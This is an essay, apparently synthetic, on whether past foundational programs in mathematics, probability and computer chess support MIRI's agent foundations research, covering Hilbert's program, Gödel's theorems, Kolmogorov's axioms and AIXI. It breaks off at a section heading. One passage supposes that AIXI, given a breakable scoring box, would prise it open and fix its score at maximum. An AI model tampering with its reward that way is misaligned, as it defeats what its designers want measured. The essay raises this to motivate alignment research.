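# Failed and disappointing foundational programs as precedents for alignment theory

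## Agent foundations and the idea of a foundational program

A foundational program is an organised effort to base a field on exact definitions or axioms, which is expected to settle the field's problems or improve its practice. Mathematics, statistics, physics and computer science have all had such programs. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to prove that the axioms of mathematics could never lead to a contradiction. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Labs, published an exact measure of information. Some programs gave practitioners tools they still use, while others missed their goals or left daily work largely unchanged.

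Agent foundations is a recent program of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. AI researchers extend the word to software that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. To make advanced AI safe, researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical theories of agents' reasoning, decisions and goals. Formal agency theory is the set of definitions and theorems they hope to produce. Much of the work has come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The program's supporters and critics both appeal to the history of science, so the record of earlier programs is worth examining.

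### Four outcomes

The simplest test of a program is whether it achieved the goal its founders stated. A program may also change practice, which we can judge by how much practitioners do differently because of the foundation. It may yield by-products, which are useful results outside the stated goal. And it may make concepts clearer, so that people stop making a certain kind of mistake even if they never apply a theorem. Each historical case below gets a verdict on all four, because a program can do well on one and badly on another.

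Founders tend not to distinguish between these outcomes. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, for example, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) blamed the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence for holding up AI research, and compared the situation with set theory before mathematicians repaired its paradoxes with a formal system. He offered a definition and said he believed rigorous foundations would speed up progress in the field as a whole. These are separate claims, because the definition could be sound without helping anyone build AI faster.

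### Axioms, proofs and consistency

An axiom is a statement that a theory assumes without proof. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, which are rules for deriving new statements, called theorems, from earlier ones. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A computer can check such a list without understanding it.

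The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a formal system for the whole numbers. Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol for "the next number after", and signs for addition and multiplication. One axiom makes x + 0 equal to x. Another makes x plus the number after y equal to the number after x + y. These two are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. Since 1 is the number after 0, 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0. But 1 + 0 is 1, and the number after 1 is 2. Further axioms permit induction, which means that if zero has some property, and the property always carries over from a number to the next, then every number has it.

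A system is consistent if no statement and its negation are both theorems. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation is a theorem. An inconsistent system is useless because every statement in its language is a theorem, including the false ones. To see why, suppose A and not-A are both theorems. Then "A or B" follows from A for any statement B, and B follows from "A or B" and not-A.

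### Expected utility

Theories of rational choice start from the expected utility of an act. Utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

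Changing the three utilities to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the order of preference the same but reverses the advice. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. So the gaps between the numbers must mean something, and it is not obvious what.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to give utility numbers a meaning. Suppose the walker can choose between a certain walk with the umbrella and a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. A cautious walker with utilities of 10 for the best outcome, 5 for the umbrella and 0 for the worst accepts the lottery once the chance of the best outcome passes one half, because 5 lies halfway between 0 and 10. For a bolder walker with utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the chance only has to pass one in three, because 4 lies a third of the way from 2 to 8. The weather forecast amounts to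 a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome, which the bolder walker accepts and the cautious one declines.

In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a theorem about any agent whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Its preferences are never circular. For any outcome that ranks between a better one and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. Mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for the choice of its zero and unit. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, theorems of this type supply the most compelling arguments for the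 rule that rational choices maximise expected utility, because they derive it from modest and plausible constraints. They do not specify what the agent should want, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's version takes the probabilities as given.

### AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power

Real agents seldom know the probabilities needed to calculate expected utility. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined expected utility with Ray Solomonoff's general method of prediction. The resulting agent, called AIXI, can be defined in one line.

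AIXI interacts with its environment in rounds. In each round it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, such as +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. To choose an action, it considers every computer program that could be producing what it receives and discards those that conflict with the record so far. It weights each remaining program by one half raised to the power of the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then looks ahead through every sequence of actions and responses until the end of its lifetime, uses the weights to average the total reward across programs, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

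No computer can run AIXI, because some candidate programs run forever without producing anything and no general procedure can tell which ones. A machine could at most generate a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right answer, with no sign of when it has settled. Hutter therefore describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Unlimited computing power is a simplifying assumption that everyone involved knows to be false. Hutter still thought the definition was useful. He called AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at, and could point to an approximation that had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a small version of poker by trial and error alone. But those are tiny environments, and success in them is weak evidence for the faster progress he expected in AI generally.

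The second idealisation, that AIXI stands outside its world, matters more to agent foundations. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no clear boundary across which inputs and outputs pass, she is smaller than the world she must model, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Any real machine is in Emmy's position, and Demski and Garrabrant call the study of agents in that position embedded agency.

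AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable. If its world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is therefore not among its candidates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that any guarantee that assumes otherwise no longer applies. Researchers have usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct way of embedding AIXI fails. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains both positive and negative results on an embedded variant.

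### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research plan in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They use "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they doubt that testing alone could ever justify confidence in such a system. They illustrate this with an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution.

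Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a formal understanding of both what problem a system is meant to solve and why that particular system should solve it. The second part has to wait until the systems exist, but work on the first can begin at once, and their model for it was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of one it would be hard to justify trusting a practical chess program. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for computer chess.

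The central part of the agenda is called highly reliable agent design. It is the search for agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined, and it has four topics. The agenda also covers agents that tolerate human error and ways of specifying goals.

Work on realistic world-models addresses the problem that AIXI leaves open. If the agent is part of the world, researchers have to specify which possible worlds contain it and what makes one of them simpler than another. Goals are also hard to specify. A designer who wants the agent to produce diamond might define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent's best model of the world is written in quantum physics, someone then has to identify the atoms in that model.

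Expected utility theory leaves a gap in decision theory. It tells an agent to work out what would happen after each possible action and pick the best, but a deterministic program will in fact take only one action, and it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two choices must match, so cooperating brings the better result. An agent using standard causal reasoning, however, holds the copy's action fixed while varying its own, and so defects. A satisfactory theory would account for the logical link between the two choices. It would also have to handle an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one whose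 choice matches only 98 per cent of the time.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. In one example, a box holds a complicated Rube Goldberg machine, and a ball put in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe someone who does not know which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who does know the machine knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner may have the complete blueprint and still lack the time to trace the ball's path, and the theory was meant to describe what such a reasoner should believe.

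The last topic is Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot predict what the successor will do in every case, because a successor it could fully predict would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. The obvious ground is that the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent reasons soundly, but Kurt Gödel discovered a limit on formal systems that obstructs this argument.

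Soares and Fallenstein grant that theory has in many cases come after application. They still argue for starting on theory early, because the stakes are high and because they suspect ordinary AI research may never have to fix flawed methods of reasoning if those methods are good enough to produce a very capable system. They accept that such early work might prove irrelevant, but judge that the smaller risk.

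### Deconfusion

Four years later the emphasis had moved. Nate Soares (2018), in an update written with other MIRI staff, described the institute's work as deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. He adds that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Georg Cantor and his successors later resolved the puzzle. In their theory, two collections have the same size if their members can be paired one to one, and adding eight members to an endless list leaves its size unchanged. Subtracting infinity from infinity, however, has no single answer. Removing all the whole numbers from the whole numbers leaves nothing, but removing only those from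 8 upwards leaves eight numbers (0 to 7). A student can now learn in an afternoon what Cantor's predecessors could not work out, and Soares sees passing on understanding in this way as the point of deconfusion.

His other main example is from physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, in Soares's telling, reduced those pages to three lines of mathematics. Soares puts MIRI's own research at the Faraday stage, at best. He also counts the formal foundations of mathematics among past successes of deconfusion, so a program that failed at its stated goal could still count as a success by his standard.

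On this view the solutions are meant to give future developers a clear view of the problem, not to tell engineers directly how to build an aligned system. Soares writes that machine-learning researchers do not use logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and that they are "not supposed to". It excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory. Demski and Garrabrant take a similar view. They do not expect an AI system to fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals", and they liken their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering.

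Soares does expect theory to affect practice eventually, and he describes two ways it might. It might be used like interval arithmetic, in which a computer carries an upper and a lower bound through each calculation. Interval arithmetic doesn't make calculations faster, and people use it only to be sure that the error stays within limits. Or it might be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. A theory of the first kind would be easy to detect in practitioners' work, but one of the second kind would be much harder to detect.

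All of this makes the program hard to judge while it is under way. Soares admits that the evidence that a result has reduced confusion consists mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. If a critic objects that nobody uses the results, defenders will reply that nobody should be using them yet. That is a fair reply for a young program, but it will not remain fair indefinitely. Soares writes that the findings must eventually influence how people build AI, and that researchers must gain the understanding before somebody builds a machine with general intelligence.

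## The arguments from past successes and past failures

Agent foundations needs to develop its theory before advanced AI is built, so its supporters look for earlier fields in which theory came before the technology. Nate Soares argued in a 2015 essay on MIRI's approach to research that this has happened often.

### The argument from success

One of Soares's premises is that people are bad at predicting technology but have a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations decades in advance when they put in enough effort. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation that proved useful once computers existed. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its axioms, and Shannon and his contemporaries worked out how a computer could play chess.

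Another premise is a test for where theory is missing. If researchers could not say how to solve a problem on a computer the size of Jupiter, they do not yet understand it, and it is too early to design a practical program. Many problems in AI pass this test. Suppose a box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. On a vast computer, AIXI with a limit on the length of its candidate programs would learn to answer well, but only if the box is indestructible. AIXI never examines the inside of a candidate program and selects only for the score that comes out, so if the box can break, the best plan very likely involves prising it open and fixing the score at its maximum.

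Soares's example of a problem that fails the test is the diamond-making goal from the 2014 agenda. A program can't read a diamond score from its environment, so it would have to identify the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, even after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program, however large the computer.

Soares also argued that concepts discovered this way will carry over to whatever machines people eventually build, even if nobody ever runs the ideal solution. A chess program, for example, can't search every line of play, but it still depends on the idea of searching them. If all this is right, theoretical work done now will make later AI systems more reliable.

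Some readers of the essay criticised the Jupiter test. One argued that imagining unlimited computing power draws attention to the wrong difficulty. The question of what happens to "diamond" when particles replace atoms in an agent's model assumes that the agent has one true, maximally detailed model of the world. According to the commenter, a machine with limited resources would instead switch between several models, some coarse and some fine. Its designers would have to link the models so that the goal meant the same thing in each, but the commenter expected ordinary machine-learning research to solve that problem anyway. On this view, solving the idealised problem might not help with the real one.

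Luke Muehlhauser had already described a similar path from theory to practice in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data in seconds. But Muehlhauser warned that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. For example, he thought some sophisticated thinkers were wrong, for subtle reasons, to call Solomonoff's method of prediction a perfect theory of induction. Agent foundations is trying to turn philosophy into mathematics, so his warning is hard to reconcile with Soares's confidence in the record.

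### Chess

In the 2015 essay, Soares returned to Poe and to Shannon's account of perfect play, and added that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion forty-six years after Shannon's paper. Deep Blue did win a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, but it lost that match and only won the rematch in 1997.

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes perfect play only briefly. Because the rules force every game to end, a machine could in principle follow every line of play to its last move, mark it as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards to the best move now. Shannon cited von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory for the underlying result that every position is either a draw or a forced win for one side. He set the method aside because it would take too long. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side multiplies the possibilities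 by roughly 1,000, and a 40-move game has about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon's stated aim was a program that played a "tolerably good" game.

Shannon's proposed program has the same structure as perfect play, with substitutes for the parts no machine could carry out. A perfect player needs a function that gives each position a value of 1 if it is won, 0 if it is drawn and −1 if it is lost. Shannon replaced this with a rough score that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns. The machine looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the machine. In his example, White has three possible moves, and Black's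 best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

Even looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at a million evaluations a second, and the machine would still play badly. Shannon therefore suggested following checks and captures further and ignoring pointless moves. He drew on Adriaan de Groot's experiments, in which chess masters analysed positions aloud. One master had considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

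The example partly supports Soares, because the practical program does approximate the ideal one. It is less clear how much the practical program owes to the ideal, since Shannon remarked that chess players already calculate this way. The example is also poor evidence that theory can precede practice by decades. Shannon was writing for computers that already existed or were under construction, and he mentioned a plan to try a simple strategy on one of them. By 1914, Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had already built a machine that followed explicit rules to force checkmate with a king and rook against a king. The forty-six years are how long engineers took to reach the level of a world champion, and they had been building chess programs for most of that time.

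Poe had written about a supposed chess-playing automaton, which in fact concealed a human player. He argued, among other things, that it could not be a true machine because it sometimes lost, and a true machine would always win. Shannon objected that it is easier to build a machine that wins occasionally than one that always wins. Poe had considered only perfect play, and most of Shannon's paper is about how to manage with less than perfect play.

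The paper did well on the four outcomes set out earlier. Shannon reached his stated goal, and later programs, including Deep Blue, searched ahead to a limited depth and scored the positions they reached. He also cleared up the confusion about whether a machine could play chess. He hoped that work on chess would, as a by-product, lead to machines that translated languages, but useful translation eventually came from statistical methods and neural networks.

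### Probability before and after the axioms

Soares considered probability a particularly good analogy. He wrote that people who tried to formalise uncertainty had reasoned themselves into paradoxes for hundreds of years, until Kolmogorov and others succeeded, and that this work then inspired many tools for reasoning under uncertainty. But the dates do not fit this account well.

Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933 in a 62-page book. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) lists six of them. They concern a set of possible outcomes and a collection of events, each of which is a set of outcomes.

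1. If two events belong to the collection, so do "either happens", "both happen" and "the first happens without the second".
2. The certain event, which contains every outcome, belongs to the collection.
3. Every event has a probability, which is a number no smaller than zero.
4. The certain event has a probability of 1.
5. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.
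6. If each event in an endless sequence lies inside the one before, and no outcome belongs to them all, their probabilities shrink towards zero.

One such sequence consists of the events that a coin first lands heads after toss 10, after toss 11, after toss 12 and so on. The sixth axiom adds a requirement only when there are infinitely many events. Kolmogorov admitted that its practical meaning was hard to explain, because any process that people observe gives only finitely many events.

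Most of the arithmetic was two centuries old. By 1718 Abraham de Moivre had derived the addition rule and a multiplication rule by counting equally likely cases. These rules are enough to show that the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards is 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221.

People who needed probability used it without waiting for better foundations. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) describes British statisticians who passed quickly over the mathematics to work on errors of observation, the subject of an 1861 book by the astronomer George Airy. In the 1870s, Ludwig Boltzmann used probability to explain why processes such as the spread of heat do not reverse themselves. Reversal would require a return to states so improbable that they never occur in practice. In insurance, the actuary Arne Fisher published a textbook in 1915 that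 brought the methods of Scandinavian statisticians to English-speaking readers.

Mathematicians had also resolved well-known paradoxes without the axioms. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand described three boxes with two drawers each. One box holds two gold medals, one holds two silver medals, and one holds a medal of each kind. Someone picks a box at random, opens a drawer and sees gold. Two boxes remain possible, so the chance of having the mixed box seems to rise from one in three to one in two. But seeing silver would have the same effect, and it makes no sense for a probability to rise whatever one sees. Henri Poincaré solved the paradox by counting drawers. Three drawers contain gold and only one of them is in the mixed box, so the chance is still one in three.

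In another puzzle, Bertrand asked how likely two random points on a sphere are to lie within a sixth of a degree of each other. Comparing lengths along the great circle through both points gives an answer more than 400 times as large as comparing areas on the sphere. Émile Borel explained in 1909 why comparing lengths is wrong. A circle has no width, so one has to imagine a thin bundle of circles through the first point, which is narrow near that point and widest a quarter of the way round. The second point is therefore less likely to fall close to the first than it would be if the bundle had the same width everywhere. Kolmogorov later added a formal rule for such cases. Shafer and Vovk count this rule as a philosophical advance, but they do not think it can fully replace Borel's explanation.

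The axioms were slow to have any effect. In 1937, according to Shafer and Vovk, nobody was yet making real use of their abstractness. The statistician Harald Cramér adopted them in textbooks of 1937 and 1946 but did not need anything new in them. They became the generally accepted foundation only after Joseph Doob showed in 1953 how to apply them properly to processes that vary randomly over time. Ten years later Kolmogorov complained that their success in pure mathematics had led many mathematicians to lose interest in how probability applies to the world.

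Kolmogorov achieved his stated goal of giving a complete and uncluttered account of ideas already in circulation. He also made conditional probability clearer, and the gaps he left gave younger mathematicians good problems to work on. But his axioms had little influence on practice outside mathematical research. Soares could instead cite older parts of probability theory, such as Bayesian inference, the method of updating probabilities on new evidence. He pointed out that a learner that initially gives a hypothesis zero probability can never come to believe it, which is useful to know when designing a learner. But the older theory developed over two centuries while people were already using it, so it is a weak precedent for laying foundations in advance.

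### The argument from disappointment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey looked for precedents and was disappointed. He led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had funded MIRI. He granted that basic science has an outstanding record, citing Maxwell, Einstein and Turing. But he had doubts about a narrower kind of theory, a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning, which he took to be the aim of highly reliable agent design. He had found no case in which such a theory had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff's method came close to this kind of theory, but neither seemed to have been useful in real systems. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this a much weaker benefit than MIRI was promising. He also allowed that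 perhaps nobody had tried hard enough.

Dewey first considered a case in which highly reliable agent design reached maturity while researchers did relatively little other work on alignment. He gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people to build aligned systems in that case. One reason the figure was low was the lack of precedents. Another was that most AI researchers were unenthusiastic, including the outside academics whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review MIRI's papers.

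He then took other alignment research into account. If researchers could train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, formal theory would have little left to add. This lowered his estimate from 20 to about 10 per cent, which he considered the relevant figure for decisions. The drop reflects his optimism about a rival approach, not the historical precedents, so someone who thought less of that approach could accept everything he said about precedents and stay at 20.

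Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field already used, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and search through a tree of actions, and so added little for anyone who knew them. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful basic theory. His point about AIXI is fair, but it weakens his earlier case. Kolmogorov's book also combined ideas mathematicians already used, so by the same standard it should not count for much either. Soares had also appealed to work on AIXI in 2015. He noted that the founders of the AI company DeepMind had named the completion of a thesis by Shane Legg, Hutter's collaborator, as one of four signs that the time was right to start on general AI.

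Dewey's search found no successes, but that means little if there were few serious attempts, and he did not say how many there had been.

### Necessary, useful or worth the cost

Some of this disagreement comes from the phrase "theory helps", which can express any of three claims that need different evidence: that practice will fail without theory, that practice will go better with it, or that theory is a better use of effort than the alternatives.

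Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the arguments for work on highly reliable agent designs into four types. The most modest is incidental utility, the argument that the research teaches people something relevant to safety. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory helps researchers understand how an AI system with a flawed decision procedure might fail. The incidental utility argument doesn't depend on precedent, because one can judge each result by itself.

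The argument from deconfusion is that people were once deeply confused about infinity and electromagnetism but later learned to think clearly about them, so the same may happen with agency. Its supporters compare aligning AI without such understanding to aiming a rocket at the Moon without calculus.

Rice and Manheim call the other two arguments precise specification and prediction. The first is that a theory could be exact enough for people to build at least one aligned system from the ground up. The second is that a theory could be exact enough for people to predict roughly how any agent will behave, even one whose workings nobody understands. Both arguments depend mainly on whether such a theory exists. Past successes make this somewhat more likely and Dewey's search makes it somewhat less likely, but neither is conclusive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suspects that good reasoning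 is messy in its details, in which case no neat theory would capture it. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made the argument from prediction, though some critics seemed to have it in mind.

All these arguments, except the one from incidental utility, are meant to show that alignment is impossible without this kind of research. Success stories such as Shannon's paper are evidence that theory can be useful, but showing that it is necessary would require examples of fields where practice failed until the theory arrived. Probability is a counterexample, since insurers and physicists managed without the axioms. Soares himself thought that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without any formal understanding of probability, and claimed only that they would have found it harder to design highly reliable systems.

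MIRI's case for necessity rests instead on the danger of trial and error with a machine more intelligent than its designers. The designers might get no second attempt, whereas an insurer who sets a premium too low can raise it the following year. This difference is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the insurance example. But MIRI's argument is about AI, and the history of science neither supports nor undermines it.

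Whether the work is worth doing depends on what else the same people and money could do. Dewey still saw a case for Open Philanthropy funding it, despite his 10 per cent estimate. Few other funders were interested, so the foundation's support could make a real difference if the work proved valuable. But the work attracted few AI researchers to the field, and he expected most of the benefit of the foundation's safety grants to come from attracting them. He wanted the research to continue at about the scale MIRI had already reached, and was ambivalent about paying for more.

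## Hilbert's program: a goal that was proved unreachable

Hilbert's program is the clearest case of a foundational program that missed its stated goal, because a theorem rules the goal out. Hilbert wanted to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all" (quoted in Zach 2005, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*). Mathematicians would first express all of mathematics in a formal system, then prove the system consistent using only elementary reasoning about finite objects, so that nobody could reasonably doubt the proof.

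### The crisis of the 1920s

Hilbert had wanted a consistency proof for the theory of the real numbers since 1900, when he put it second on his list of 23 open problems. Soon after, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic. Frege's system allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and that set is a member of itself exactly when it is not.

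The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer thought that much of ordinary mathematics relied on illegitimate reasoning about infinity. Mathematicians often prove that a number with some property exists by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that there is none, without finding the number. Brouwer rejected such proofs for infinite collections. In 1921 Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, sided with Brouwer and declared a new foundational crisis in a paper. Hilbert answered that summer with three talks in Hamburg.

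His answer relied on a proof about infinite objects being itself a finite list of symbols. Someone who distrusts infinite sets can still examine such lists and ask whether one could end in a contradiction. Hilbert called the permitted methods finitary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program* explains, their basic objects are rows of strokes, such as 11 and 111. One can join and compare rows, and see that 11 followed by 111 is the same row as 111 followed by 11. One can also check any property that a calculation settles, such as whether a number is prime. A general statement such as 1 + n = n + 1 is acceptable only as a rule that yields a definite claim for each given number. No finitary argument may treat the numbers as a finished infinite collection.

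Hilbert gave examples of finitary methods but never an exact definition. William Tait later argued that finitary methods coincide with primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system that allows induction only for properties a calculation can check. Georg Kreisel's broader analysis extends them as far as Peano arithmetic.

Besides ruling out contradictions, a finitary consistency proof would have justified using infinite sets to prove certain statements about whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) gives Hilbert's own example from 1927, Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose somebody proved the theorem using infinite sets, but it was false. Some four numbers would then form a counterexample, and the system could verify them by plain arithmetic, so it would contain both the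 theorem and its refutation. A finitary proof of consistency would exclude this, so mathematicians could keep using infinite sets knowing that any result of this checkable kind was true.

By 1930 Hilbert's group believed much of the work was done. In the winter of 1921–22 Hilbert and his assistant Paul Bernays had proved the consistency of a system without the phrases "for all" and "there exists", though such a system is already finitary, so its consistency was hardly in doubt. Wilhelm Ackermann tried to extend the method to analysis, the theory behind calculus, but his proof contained an error. Von Neumann then published a correct proof for a system without induction, and Ackermann revised his own. In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that arithmetic was finished and that analysis lacked only one elementary theorem. Ackermann's revised proof was also wrong, but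 in April 1931 Bernays wrote that he had gone over it repeatedly and thought it correct. Von Neumann found the counterexample only after Gödel's work had led people to doubt the proof.

### Gödel's two theorems

Early in 1930 Gödel was working on Hilbert's program, trying to prove analysis consistent on the assumption that arithmetic is true. He found instead that formal systems of the usual strength are incomplete, and he announced this result, his first incompleteness theorem, at a conference in Königsberg that September.

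His proof begins by coding formulas as numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these numbers as exponents of the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded as a number too. This makes "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" a relation between numbers, which Peano arithmetic can prove or refute for any particular pair. Let Prov(A) be the arithmetical sentence that some number is the code of a proof of A.

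Gödel then needed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Some formulas have a blank for a number. Let B be the one that reads "putting the number __ into the blank of the formula with that code gives a sentence with no proof", and let b be its code. Putting b into the blank in B gives a sentence, G, which is true exactly when putting b into the blank of the formula with code b gives a sentence with no proof. The formula with code b is B, so the sentence with no proof is G itself. This reasoning can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that G is equivalent to not-Prov(G).

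Suppose the system proves G. Some number codes that proof, and the system can prove that it does, so it proves Prov(G). But G is equivalent to not-Prov(G), so the system also proves not-Prov(G) and is inconsistent. Suppose instead that a consistent system proves not-G. It then proves that G has a proof, although for each number it also proves that the number does not code one. Gödel excluded such systems by assuming slightly more than consistency, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence that makes the extra assumption unnecessary. So the system leaves G undecided, and since G has no proof, G is true. Adding G as an axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has its own undecided sentence.

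The second theorem comes from repeating part of this argument inside the system. The standard proof uses three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, states them for a system T and any sentences A and B:

1. If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
2. T proves that if Prov(A implies B) and Prov(A) both hold, so does Prov(B).
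3. T proves that if Prov(A) holds, so does Prov(Prov(A)).

Let Con(T) be the sentence that 0 = 1 has no proof in T. Reasoning within T, suppose that G has a proof. By condition 3, Prov(G) has a proof too. T also proves that G implies not-Prov(G), so by conditions 1 and 2 there is a proof of not-Prov(G). Prov(G) and its negation would then both have proofs, and so would 0 = 1. T therefore proves that if Con(T) holds, G has no proof. Since "G has no proof" is equivalent to G, a proof of Con(T) in T would give a proof of G in T, which is impossible if T is consistent.

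Von Neumann, who was in the audience at Königsberg, found the second incompleteness theorem independently of Gödel and saw what it meant for Hilbert's program. A finitary proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent could presumably be rewritten inside Peano arithmetic, where no such proof exists. A finitary consistency proof for set theory is even further out of reach, because set theory contains arithmetic. The one gap in this argument was the assumption that every finitary proof can be rewritten this way. In 1931 both Gödel and Bernays thought that some finitary methods might not be formalizable in the systems in question. Since about 1934, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone has accepted that the finitary methods in use before Gödel can all be formalized in Peano arithmetic. The derivability conditions also lead to Löb's theorem, a related limit on agents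 that try to trust their own reasoning.

### What logicians rescued

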